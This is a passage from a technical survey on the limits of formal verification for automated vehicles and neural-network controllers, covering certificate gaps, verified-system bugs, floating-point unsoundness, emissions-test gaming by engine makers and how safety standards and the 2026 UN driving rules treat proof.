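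The specification was stricter than any drive because it let the fog's strength vary independently at each position. To reach 1.179, the fog must have whatever strength pushes the steering furthest in one direction at each position, even if that means thick fog at one point and almost none 14 metres further on. A lap in the simulator uses one strength for the whole road, and no single strength took the bias past the tolerance in either case. Real fog is patchy, but it doesn't vary according to its effect on the steering network. A specification that limited how much the strength could change between neighbouring positions would be more realistic but harder to check, because the verifier could no longer treat each position separately.

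The refusal in fog may still point to a real weakness. The car came within 0.24 feet of the limit, and even the teacher network used 70 to 77 percent of the budget in fog. Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen more mixed-trained networks for the arterial and drove them for 83 laps under a stricter limit. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it. At night the car never strayed more than 1.00 foot, so those drives give no similar reason for concern.

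Ghalan and colleagues attribute the difference in certification results to the roads themselves. Neither smaller networks nor the highway's image resolution made fog easier to certify on the arterial. The arterial's tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 metres on the highway. Their explanation is plausible, but comparing two roads can't show which feature of the roads matters.

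### Whether a blend is real fog

Thin fog is not a faded version of thick fog. Under Koschmieder's law, the optical model that Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use to add fog to clear photographs, fog's share of a pixel depends on the distance d to whatever the pixel shows:

share = 1 − e^(−βd),

where β is the density of the fog. Take β = 0.03 per metre as full strength, and compare fog of half that density with a half-strength blend:

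| Distance | Full fog | Half the density | Blend at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| 100 m | 95% | 78% | 48% |

The blend is nearly right close to the car but leaves distant parts of the road much too clear. No single value of s matches the thinner fog at both distances, since that would take s = 0.54 at 10 metres and s = 0.82 at 100 metres.

The other conditions have similar problems. As the sun sinks, the edge of a shadow moves across the road, but a blend darkens the whole shaded area gradually. The simulator turns on the headlights at night, so a blend of day and night shows the headlights partly on.

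How much this matters depends on how the network reacts, which is hard to judge by eye. Ghalan and colleagues had first tried Koschmieder's law. It reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, accounting for about 85 percent of the variation in the road area of the images. But they rejected the formula because the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's fog. The network could also react too strongly to the blends, because the simulator rendered only the two end images. The violation at s = 0.41 is established only for blended images, so a violation in moderate fog remains a prediction.

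### The reaction time and the speed

The arterial verdicts are more sensitive to T than the highway ones. The tolerance is proportional to 1/T², so a shorter T allows a larger steering error. If T were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85, the fog result of 1.01 would be within the tolerance. At 1.5 seconds, roughly how long a human driver takes to react to a surprise, the fog result would be 0.66, and the two refused patterns would drop from 1.179 and 1.210 to 0.78 and 0.80. The clear-trained network would still violate the tolerance in low sun, at 1.23, and at night, where its result would fall from about 13 times the tolerance to about 8.5. Since T came from a different road, the low-sun violation is much better evidence of a problem at intermediate strengths than the fog violation.

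Speed has the same squared effect. At 60 mph, a more usual highway speed, the tolerance would shrink to a ninth, or about 0.09 degrees, if T stayed the same. A network with a bias of a fifth of the 20 mph tolerance would then be well over the limit. The networks also do far less than a complete driving system, since they control only the steering, use one camera and never handle an intersection.

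Nobody appears to have published a reply to the study or an independent replication. Ghalan and colleagues have released their code, networks and images, and CARLA lets users adjust fog density and the sun's height. Another group could therefore render moderate fog or a partly lowered sun directly and test whether the network trained in clear weather leaves its lane.

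## What a certificate leaves unproved and testing must check

The steering certificates were proofs about blended images and a simple formula for drift. Whether they also apply to a real car in real fog depends on evidence from outside the proof, and the same is true of every certificate. Let S be the running system, X the conditions it has to handle, and φ everything that its users need from it. A verifier works instead with a model M, a declared set D and a written specification ψ. It proves that

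for all x in D: M satisfies ψ at x,

while the users need to know that

for all x in X: S satisfies φ at x.

The second statement can be false in five ways even when the first is true. The specification may omit a hazard, the declared set may omit real conditions, the model may describe the vehicle or its sensors wrongly, and the running code may differ from the verified code. Two parts certified separately may also fail in combination. Rechecking the proof would not reveal any of these problems, because the proof contains no mistake.

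### A specification that omits a hazard

The specification for the invented car requires only that the car not touch the obstacle. A car that brakes hard for every shadow satisfies this, even though another car could hit it from behind. FMVSS No. 127 covers that hazard separately, with two false-activation tests.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar omission in IronFleet, a verified program that keeps copies of the same data on several servers. Its specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a program could have carried out a single request to add 1 to a counter twice and still satisfied the specification.

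A verifier takes the specification as given, so it cannot find a missing requirement. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the specification itself and proving properties of it. For the counter, an engineer could write a run in which one request adds 2 and check whether the specification rejects it. The engineer could also try to prove that an application using the servers works, relying only on their specification. The proof will fail if the specification omits something the application needs. Neither check helps with a hazard nobody has thought of, which is one reason to keep running road trials and studying crash reports.

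### A runway camera and the images it might record

One way to declare a set of inputs for a network that uses a camera is to blend clear and foggy images. Another is to replace the camera with a generative model, a neural network trained to produce realistic images, as Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. (This is a different Katz from the one who developed Reluplex.)

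The example is a simulated Cessna taxiing down a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network uses images from a wing camera, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels, to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A simple rule turns these estimates into a steering angle. The generative model produces such an image from four numbers: the true position, the true heading error, and two that account for other differences, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Joining the two networks gives a single network that existing verifiers can handle, with four inputs instead of 128.

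Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, calculated the possible steering angles for each, and used reachability analysis to follow the aircraft over time. They found that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees would be near the centre line within 16 seconds and stay there.

This result covers every image the generative model can produce, and no others. One version of the model produced only views from between the dashes on the centre line. A proof based on that version could have been valid and still left out much of what the camera would record.

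Katz and colleagues checked for such omissions by calculating the distance from each of their 10,000 training images to the nearest image the model could produce. Changing one pixel from white to black counts as a distance of 1. The distances were clearly larger for the faulty version than for the one they chose. They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because values near the ends often gave unrealistic images. This did not increase the distances much.

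Even when a real image is close to its nearest generated neighbour, the controller could react differently to the two. The training images came from one simulator and one 200-metre stretch of runway, so the measurement doesn't cover the rest of the runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to later work. Engineers could collect images in those conditions and measure their distances in the same way. Unusually large distances would show that the declared set was too small, and running the controller on the images would show whether it still steered correctly.

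### Brakes that are weaker than the model

Suppose a proof for the invented car assumes that its brakes slow it at 7.5 to 8.5 m/s². In the worst case the proof covers, the car stops from 80 km/h about 1 metre short of an obstacle 45 metres away. If worn brakes slow it at only 6 m/s², the car needs 52.3 metres to stop and hits the obstacle.

A conformance test checks for such errors by comparing the model's predictions with measurements from the real system. The Segway experiment did this by matching 300 simulated runs with real ones. *ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that can also run while the system is in use. It checks whether any permitted setting of the model could have produced the measurements, within an allowed error ε.

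The method tries random settings and uses a Lipschitz constant L to rule out their neighbours. If a setting's prediction misses the measurement by d, and d is greater than ε, then every setting closer than

(d − ε)/L

must also miss by more than ε. In the braking model, a deceleration of a means that the car loses a metres per second of speed in one second, so L is 1. Suppose the car loses only 6 m/s in that second and the allowed error is 0.2. Trying a = 8 gives a miss of 2, which rules out everything within 1.8 of that value. This includes the whole permitted range, so one trial is enough to show that the model does not fit.

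If ModelGuard finds a setting that fits, the measurements are certainly consistent with the model. This does not prove that the model is right, because a model with very wide ranges would fit almost any measurements. If ModelGuard finds no setting that fits, it estimates how much of the permitted range it has ruled out. Carpenter and colleagues tried the method on two simulated systems and a real model car.

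A warning also has to come early enough to be useful. After half a second of reaction time and one second of weak braking from 80 km/h, the invented car is 14.7 metres from the obstacle but needs 21.9 metres to stop. A monitor would therefore have to detect the worn brakes during an earlier, gentler stop.

### Compilers and the code that runs

Even if the model of the vehicle is correct, the verified program may differ from the one in the car. Engineers often verify source code, which a compiler then translates into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of randomly generated inputs. Their tool, Csmith, wrote random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. A compiler whose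 result differed from the majority's was probably wrong.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs found over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, including several compilers that engineers routinely use for safety-critical systems. One version of GCC mistranslated a comparison so that 1 was greater than 255, an error that a proof about the source code would have missed.

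Csmith also found silent mistranslations in the unproved parts of CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved much of it correct. By early 2011, Csmith had tested the version then under development for about six years of processor time without finding any mistranslations. CompCert was the only compiler in the study with this result, according to a passage from the study quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog. CompCert had none of the bugs in the middle stages of translation that Csmith found in every other compiler.

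This is strong evidence that the proof prevented real errors, though only for the kinds of programs Csmith generated. For example, those programs contained no floating-point numbers, which most neural networks use.

Two tools can also disagree when neither has a bug. Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) reports that compilers followed different conventions for one detail of how C programs lay out data in memory. If a verifier assumes one convention and the compiler uses another, the verifier's proof does not cover the compiled program. Comparing the verifier's predictions with the compiled program's behaviour on random inputs can expose the mismatch.

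### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar. All three spread data across several servers, and all three had proofs that a computer had checked. By reading the code and testing it, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

| Location | System | Effect | Bugs | Fixed by April 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | IronFleet | No guarantee that each request runs exactly once | 1 | 0 |
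| Specification | Chapar | Guarantee to client programs not valid | 1 | 1 |
| Verification tools | IronFleet | Two accepted incorrect programs; one prevented verification | 3 | 3 |
| Shim, messages from clients | Verdi | Server crashes; injected commands | 2 | 0 |
| Shim, recovery after a crash | Verdi | Server crashes; incomplete recovery | 3 | 0 |
| Shim, messages between servers | Verdi | Server crashes | 3 | 2 |
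| Shim, messages between servers | Chapar | Wrong or outdated results; corrupted storage | 3 | 0 |

The shim is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network. Verdi's shim was written on the assumption that each network read would return a whole request, so the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. The fix was to keep reading until the request was complete.

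Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. In one test, a client stored the word "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored a reply. A duplicate of the first message then restored "NA", so a third client saw the reply but not the request. With the framework described in *Verdi*, developers can state such assumptions explicitly by choosing a fault model, which specifies what can go wrong in the network, but they can still choose the wrong one.

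Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching. They found many protocol bugs in unverified systems, even in mature products. The comparison favours verification, but it covers only three research prototypes, and the study left out the operating systems, the hardware and the core of the verifiers.

They also built a toolkit that mainly tests the boundary between verified and unverified code. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it with those bugs in mind, so it may do less well on others. There appears to be no published follow-up on the ten bugs that remained unfixed.

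One fault in IronFleet's verification tools made the tool accept incorrect programs when it used incompatible libraries, and another could do the same when the operating system interrupted the tool. Engineers can guard against such faults with a separate check, in which they regularly give the verifier programs they know to be wrong, as the neural-network competition does.

### Rounding in neural networks

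Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Suppose a network adds 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³, and the car brakes if the total is above 0.5. The exact total is 1, so the car should brake. But the double-precision format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1, so a computer that adds the numbers in that order rounds the first sum to 2⁵³ and gets a total of 0, and the car does not brake. If the computer adds 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ first, it gets 1 and the car brakes.

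*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses these numbers to explain why careful rounding inside the verifier does not solve the problem. Such a verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the exact answer always lies between them. But if it adds 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ first, there is nothing to round and both bounds equal 1, which excludes the 0 that the car's computer may produce. To cover the running program, the verifier has to allow for every order of addition the computer might use, and parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next.

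Szász and colleagues built networks to exploit such differences, and every verifier they tested gave bounds that did not hold when the network ran. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), found inputs that exposed the same kind of fault in two verifiers.

An alternative is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the verifiers gave a correct answer in 11 percent of cases on average, a wrong answer in 3 percent, and no definite answer in the rest.

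Of the 225 wrong answers, 215 were false alarms. In the other ten, which are more serious, a verifier called PeSCo declared faulty programs safe. The 2024 version of ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, solved 162 programs without a mistake. The 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved only 114, again without a mistake.

One of the programs computes SoftSign, a function that some networks use:

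x/(|x| + 1).

In exact arithmetic, the function never falls as x rises. In the common 32-bit format, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003, so an argument that assumes the computed function never falls would rest on a false premise. The drop is tiny, but it could change a decision very close to a threshold.

Manino and colleagues also give a rough idea of how often rounding matters in networks not designed to exploit it. They converted networks with known counterexamples into C programs, and the violation disappeared in 2 of 208 cases. This result doesn't measure how often a proof would fail to carry over, because they tested only counterexamples.

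For a network with a single input, engineers can avoid the problem by testing every value. Manino and colleagues tested all of the roughly 2.15 billion 32-bit numbers from −2 to 3. For larger networks, engineers can fix the order and precision of the calculations and require a margin larger than the greatest possible rounding error. Comparing the deployed network with the verified version on the actual hardware can reveal a mistake in these assumptions, but it checks only a sample of inputs.

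### Two certificates that fail in combination

Suppose the invented car brakes at 8 m/s² on standard tyres and 7 m/s² on winter tyres. One certificate covers standard tyres at every speed from 10 to 80 km/h. Another covers both types of tyre at 70 km/h. Both certificates are correct, but neither covers winter tyres at 80 km/h, where the car needs 46.4 metres to stop and hits the obstacle.

Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) prove in *CAGE* that separate certificates for a discrete and a continuous factor do not, in general, cover the two together. They study AI agents that act on records from other software. In their main example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The limit is 0.60 if the score came from a credit check and 0.52 if from a sanctions screen. The record names the credit check, but that label may be out of date, and the true score may be up to 0.10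 higher.

If only the score is wrong, the true score could be as high as 0.56, which is still below the credit-check limit of 0.60. If only the label is wrong, the score of 0.46 is still below the sanctions limit of 0.52. If both are wrong, the true score could be 0.56, above the sanctions limit of 0.52, which would make the approval unsafe. The same is true for any recorded score above 0.42 and up to 0.50. In general, if a wrong label shifts the limit by Δ and the score is off by up to ε, the range of recorded scores that are unsafe only when both are wrong has a width equal to the smaller of Δ and ε.

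The remedy is to certify the full continuous range separately for each discrete value. For the car, that means one certificate covering every speed on standard tyres and another covering every speed on winter tyres. With several discrete factors, each combination of values needs its own certificate.

Delattre and colleagues also applied the method to French rules for social housing, in which the income ceiling depends on the zone. They generated cases close to the ceilings, and 1,773 of these fell into the joint gap. A check of the recorded values approved all of them, while the combined certificate approved none. Between 3.5 and 12 percent of cases fell into joint gaps, depending on the experiment, but the team did not measure how common such gaps are in deployed systems.

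The combined certificate also fails to approve many decisions that may be safe. On data from real card transactions, the exact version approved 57 percent automatically and would have sent the rest to a person. Another version used a trained network in place of the written rules. In one experiment, 8.2 percent of its certified approvals were unsafe because the certificate covered the network, which did not always match the rules.

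### The objection to program proof

Philosophers and computer scientists debated these limits long before anyone verified a neural network. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. They read the proof, explain it to colleagues and use the result in other work, which exposes mistakes. The three argued that proofs about programs could not earn trust this way because they are long, tedious and of little interest beyond one program, so hardly anyone would read them.

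James Fetzer objected in 1988 that a proof can show what follows from assumptions about an abstract machine, but a running program is a physical process. Proof cannot settle whether a particular computer matches those assumptions, so this has to be checked by observation.

Machine-checked proofs answer much of the first objection. A computer checks every step, so trust no longer depends on people reading the proof carefully, although they still have to trust the checking program. The results for CompCert and the verified protocols suggest that this works in practice. Lipton's own blog quoted the CompCert result 40 years after his paper. The social process is still necessary for the specification, which people have to read and which is usually much shorter than the program. Fonseca and colleagues found two of their bugs in the specification.

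The usual reply to Fetzer accepts his point and makes the assumptions explicit. University of Washington course slides on Verdi listed what its users had to trust: the shim, the proof checker, the programming language OCaml and the operating system. All eight bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in Verdi were in the shim, so testers using the list would have looked in the right place. But the list did not mention that the shim expected each read to return a whole request, which a tester would have needed to know to write the test that exposed the crash.

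### Testing the assumptions and monitoring them in service

Once engineers have stated an assumption precisely, they can test it before the product goes on sale and monitor it afterwards. For the invented car, a safety case (the structured argument that it is acceptably safe) might include these checks:

| Assumption in the proof | Test before sale | Monitor in service |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects an obstacle at 45 metres or more | Vary the light, the weather and the type of obstacle | Compare the camera with the radar |
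| The system reacts within 0.5 seconds | Time the production computer under full load | Record each delay and raise an alarm if one is too long |
| The brakes slow the car by at least 7.5 m/s² | Test worn, cold and wet brakes on several surfaces | Compare expected and measured braking at ordinary stops |
| The car runs the verified program | Compare the compiled program with the verified model | Check the software's digital signature at start-up |

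Engineers can run only a finite number of tests, so a failure could still lie between them. But the proof already covers every speed from 10 to 80 km/h, so engineers testing the brakes can concentrate on the conditions that affect braking instead of repeating their tests for every combination of speed and detection distance.

The experiments with CAGE show why monitoring has to continue after approval. The certificate applied only if a risk score drifted by no more than 0.10, but scores could drift further once a record was about ten seconds old. As Delattre and colleagues allowed older records, the system's rate of unsafe approvals rose from 1.8 to 7.1 percent, although the certificates stayed correct for every record within the declared range. A monitor can enforce an age limit by rejecting old records, but no limit under a minute both covered most records and kept the rate below 1 percent.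 Delattre and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the score immediately before each decision.

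## How standards treat untested values and when they should ask for proof

Testing a proof's assumptions and monitoring them in service costs money, and a maker may skip both unless required to do them. Standards differ in what they require for conditions that no test reaches. Some let the inspector choose the test point, as US vehicle law does with the word "any". Others set a limit over a whole region of operation, have the maker declare results that an inspector spot-checks, or require a written safety case. Very few require a mathematical proof.

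### Diesel engines tuned to a known test

American truck engines of the 1990s show what makers can do with a predictable test. To sell a heavy diesel engine, a maker had to run it in a laboratory through a fixed 20-minute sequence of speeds and loads and keep its emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, below a limit. Makers knew every second of the sequence in advance. Speed and load changed constantly during the test, whereas a long-distance truck cruises steadily for hours.

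Injecting fuel earlier makes a diesel engine use less fuel but emit more NOx. With electronic controls, engineers could set the timing separately for each driving pattern. According to the US government, seven makers, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, sold 1.3 million engines whose software kept NOx low in the test but let it rise to as much as three times the limit on the highway. The makers settled in October 1998 without admitting they had broken the law. They paid $83.4 million in penalties, and the whole settlement cost them over $1 billion.

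The invented car's faulty filter affects a narrow band of speeds, but the engines exceeded the limit over a wide range of conditions, including those in which many trucks spent most of their time. A few measurements during steady cruising would have revealed the problem, but the official test did not require them.

The settlement added a limit over a whole region, called the not-to-exceed zone. The zone includes every engine speed above

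n₁₅ = n_lo + 0.15·(n_hi − n_lo),

provided that the engine also delivers at least 30 percent of its maximum torque and of its maximum power. Here n_lo is the lowest speed at which the engine delivers half its maximum power, and n_hi is the highest at which it delivers 70 percent. If these are 1,000 and 2,000 revolutions per minute, the zone starts at 1,150. Over any 30 seconds or more in the zone, average NOx could be at most 1.25 times the laboratory limit.

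This limit applies to every half-minute of driving in the zone, but an inspector can measure only some of them. Averaging also hides short peaks. At constant power, an engine that spends 25 seconds exactly at the laboratory limit and 5 seconds at 2.5 times that limit averages 1.25 times the laboratory limit, so it passes.

The 30-second condition also excluded much real driving, since a truck that left the zone after 29 seconds produced no result. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that less than 10 percent of typical road data counted. In a December 2022 rule, it replaced the zone with averages over 300-second windows, which cover far more of a truck's operation, starting with model year 2027.

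From 2000, European regulators' steady-state test measured an engine's emissions at idle and at 12 other settings, with four loads at each of three speeds. The inspector also chose three surprise points at random, between the lowest and highest of those speeds and between 25 and 100 percent load. NOx at each of these surprise points could be at most 10 percent above the value interpolated from the surrounding settings.

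Suppose the four surrounding settings give 4.6, 4.8, 4.8 and 5.0 grams per kilowatt-hour. The interpolated value midway between them is 4.8, so the engine may emit up to 5.28 there. An engine tuned to run cleanly only near the listed settings might emit 9, and a single check at that point would detect the excess.

This rule directly tests the assumption that performance changes gradually between test points. If an engine breaks the 10 percent rule over 30 percent of the region, the chance that three random points all miss the problem is 0.7³, or about 34 percent. If it breaks the rule over only 1 percent of the region, that chance rises to 97 percent. Surprise points are therefore a good defence against tuning for fuel economy, which has to affect much of an engine's operation to be worthwhile, but a poor defence against a narrow, unintended fault.

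A maker can also tune a product to laboratory conditions. In 2015 the EPA disclosed that Volkswagen's diesel software detected when a car was undergoing an official test and ran the emission controls fully only then. Researchers at West Virginia University had already measured higher emissions on ordinary roads than in the laboratory.

### Declared results and spot checks

Euro NCAP, whose ratings have no legal force, asks the maker to commit itself before the tests. For its pedestrian head-impact and emergency-braking assessments, the maker submits predicted results for a grid of test points. Euro NCAP then runs some of the points itself. In the established form of the method, it multiplies the predicted score for the grid by

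correction factor = measured score at the chosen points / predicted score at the same points.

The protocols that took effect in January 2026 keep declared results and verification tests, and add variations on the standard scenarios. Suppose the chosen points have a predicted score of 8.0 but a measured score of 7.2. The maker's score across the whole grid, including untested points, is then multiplied by 7.2/8.0, or 0.9.

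The declaration makes the maker responsible for a claim about every grid point, and one test can refute it. But a few false claims can go undetected. If 5 of 100 declared passes are actually failures, ten randomly chosen checks have a 42 percent chance of finding at least one. The declaration also doesn't cover conditions between the grid points, so a grid at multiples of 10 km/h would still miss the faulty filter.

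The correction factor scales down a score, so it suits a rating better than a law. A car that fails at a few points may deserve four stars instead of five, but if the law requires it to pass everywhere, one confirmed failure is a violation.

### The 2026 UN rules for automated driving

Declared results require a list of scenarios, and nobody can list everything an automated car might meet. UN Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 take another approach. The UN forum in which governments agree on vehicle rules voted for both on 24 June 2026, and they cover systems that can do all the driving within their ODD. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of the forum's documents and session reports, records that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The reason, according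 to the EU's earlier rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, is that these systems are so complex that performance tests need support from the maker's documentation.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft global technical regulation. In the safety case, the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must also be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". According to Mondaq, the manufacturer must support this claim with simulation, track tests and road tests across the system's operational design domain.

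UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that simulators must meet their own credibility criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) complained that the January draft regulated even the qualifications of individual simulation staff. It also objected that the draft set no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The second objection matters for untested conditions because, without a benchmark, neither the maker nor the authority can say when the remaining gaps are small enough.

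An assessor can also run confirmatory tests. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on choosing the test scenarios (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The choice would depend on the system's features, its operational design domain (ODD) and the scenarios in its safety case. The tests could be inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and could be virtual if the simulator could handle them. SAE International, an engineering body, proposed that assessors could also request evidence on extra scenarios or variations. Under SAE's wording, also on GlobalAutoRegs, confirmatory tests check the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing.

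Under SAE's wording, the tests would work much like Euro NCAP's spot checks. If the assessor's results match the manufacturer's at a few points, the manufacturer's other results are probably accurate too. But the match provides little evidence about conditions that neither of them tested.

Failures that testing misses may show up after sale. Mondaq reports that makers must promptly report critical events, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the ODD. Suppose a fault causes one such event every 10 million km. A test fleet that drives 5 million km a year would see one every two years on average, while 10,000 customers who each drive 15,000 km a year would see the first after about 24 days on average. Monitoring is therefore much more sensitive to rare faults than testing before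 sale, but it detects them only after the public has been exposed to them.

The three kinds of validation evidence in the UN rules are all tests, so they don't include formal verification. A maker could still include a formal certificate in its safety case to support a particular claim, and the assessor would have to judge its value.

The instruments take effect at different times:

| Instrument | Timing | Legal effect |
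|---|---|---|
| GTR No. 26 | Established on 24 June 2026 | Applies to makers only once a country writes it into national law |
| Regulation No. 185 | Adopted and in force at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object | Governs approval by public authorities in countries that have not opted out |
| Guidance on both | Possible adoption in March 2027 | Explains the rules |

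The United Nations' notice of 30 July (2026) gives governments six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which does not fit UN News's expectation that the rules would enter into force about a month after the vote. The GTR went into the forum's registry on the day of the vote, with 12 parties in favour and three abstaining, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Under the procedure in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of a GTR, or explains in writing why it can't. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives the timetable for the guidance.

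### Proof as requirement, recommendation or evidence

Other safety standards do mention formal methods, but the status of these methods varies. A standard may require them, recommend them but allow another method if the maker can justify it, or accept proof as evidence without favouring it.

| Standard or guidance | Subject | Status of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| DO-333 (2011) | Aviation software | Accepted in place of some tests |
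| IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) | Electronic safety systems in general | Recommended at levels 2 and 3 of 4, highly recommended at level 4 |
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Faults in car electronics | Recommended at levels C and D, optional at A and B |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | Robustness of neural networks | Guidance for makers who choose formal methods |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards without a fault in the car | Not required; the maker justifies its choice of methods |
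| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Not required; possible evidence in a safety argument |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Autonomous products | Not required; possible evidence in a safety case |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning (second issue, 2024) | AI in aviation | Possible evidence that a trained model is stable and robust |

None of these makes proof compulsory. A maker can follow ISO 26262 at its strictest level, D, without proving any properties, although the standard highly recommends requirements-based testing of software units at every level. Even under IEC 61508 at level 4, a maker may leave out formal proof if it explains why. Only standards outside vehicle safety require formal work. The Common Criteria for computer security, for example, have seven assurance levels, and the highest requires a formal specification and a formal design. Makers choose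 which level to aim for, so this requirement applies only to those who choose the highest.

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, has the most developed rules for letting proof replace tests. It requires a sound method and requires the maker to justify the method's assumptions. Some tests are still necessary on the computer that will run the software.

The supplement also has to replace structural coverage, because an engineer who proves a requirement for all inputs may have run no tests to measure. Instead, it has engineers check whether the analysis covers each requirement completely and whether the set of requirements is complete. They also search for unintended data flows and for code that no requirement calls for. Airbus has used a proof tool called Caveat in place of some unit tests on software for the A380.

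ISO/IEC 24029-2 helps engineers state and check properties such as whether a network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly. It does not specify how large a change a car's network must withstand, so a vehicle standard that cited it would still have to set that limit.

### When a standard should require proof

A standard should require proof only where tests leave a dangerous gap and proof can close it. The danger depends partly on how much harm a failure could cause. If a seat heater fails at one untested temperature, the maker can fix it after the first complaint, but if a car fails to brake at one untested speed, someone may die before anyone reports the fault.

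The gap also depends on whether performance could change abruptly between test points and whether several factors could combine. If physics or an analysis of the code establishes a limit on how quickly the margin changes, a modest number of tests can cover the range. Software with branches, tables, separate modes or trained weights needs further analysis before anyone can rely on such a limit.

A maker who can foresee the tests may fit the product to them, as the engine makers did. Engineers with no dishonest intent will also fit a system to its tests if they fix each failure and rerun the same set until everything passes. Foreseeable tests don't justify mandating proof by themselves, because adding surprise test points takes less work. They strengthen the case for proof when the remaining failures could be too narrow for a few surprise points to find.

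Proof can cover untested values only if three further conditions hold. The specification must be precise, because a verifier can't check a requirement like "drive carefully". The input set must be bounded by conditions that someone can write down. And existing tools must be able to analyse the component with reasonable effort. If any of these conditions is missing, a mandate for proof would either block every product or push makers to prove something other than what the standard is meant to ensure.

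A standard could also make the smaller demand that the maker state what links its tested points to the untested ones, such as monotonicity or a limit on the rate of change, and support it with evidence. For the invented car without the filter, this would take a few lines of algebra, checks on the brakes and sensors, and one test at 80 km/h. The maker of the faulty car could not honestly make the same argument after reading its own code. This would often be enough for a simple mechanical system, and the authority could use it to tell which products need a full proof.

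### A braking controller, a camera network and a complete driving system

These criteria give different answers for different parts of a car:

| Criterion | Braking controller | Camera network | Complete driving system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | yes | yes | yes |
| Possible jumps or interactions | yes | yes | yes |
| Maker can foresee the tests | largely | largely | partly |
| Precise specification | yes | only for limited properties | no |
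| Bounded input set | yes | only for declared disturbances | no |
| Tractable component | usually | only small networks or small changes | no |
| Role of proof | required | accepted as evidence | required for some parts |

The braking controller here is the software that receives measured speeds and distances and decides when to brake. For a stationary obstacle at distance d, a standard could require it to command full braking whenever

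d < v·t + v²/(2a) + 1.

The first two terms are the invented car's stopping distance, and the last adds a 1-metre margin. Suppose the half-second delay t is the time the brakes take to respond to the controller's command. At 62.5 km/h the car needs 27.5 metres to stop, so the controller must command braking before the obstacle is 28.5 metres away. The faulty filter suppresses that command, and a verifier would return the speed and distance as a counterexample. The car without the fault commands braking at 45 metres and satisfies the rule at every speed from 10 to 80 km/h.

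A formula like this could also replace the word "imminent" in FMVSS No. 127, a term NHTSA declined to define. A real standard would need a longer formula to cover moving vehicles and weaker brakes, but the inputs would still be a few measured quantities with known ranges. Prebet and colleagues showed with their highway networks that verification is practical even when a small neural network makes the decision.

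It is hard for a standard to require proof that a camera network recognises every pedestrian, because nobody can specify the set of all images that contain one. A verifier can check a narrower property, such as whether the network gives the same answer when an image becomes slightly brighter. Passing that check is useful evidence about brightness, but a network can pass it and still miss a pedestrian in the original image.

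In the steering study by Ghalan and colleagues, certificates poorly predicted how much room the car had left. A standard should therefore accept certificates for camera networks as evidence, provided they state the images they cover, but base the decision mainly on random tests, guided searches and trials in real weather.

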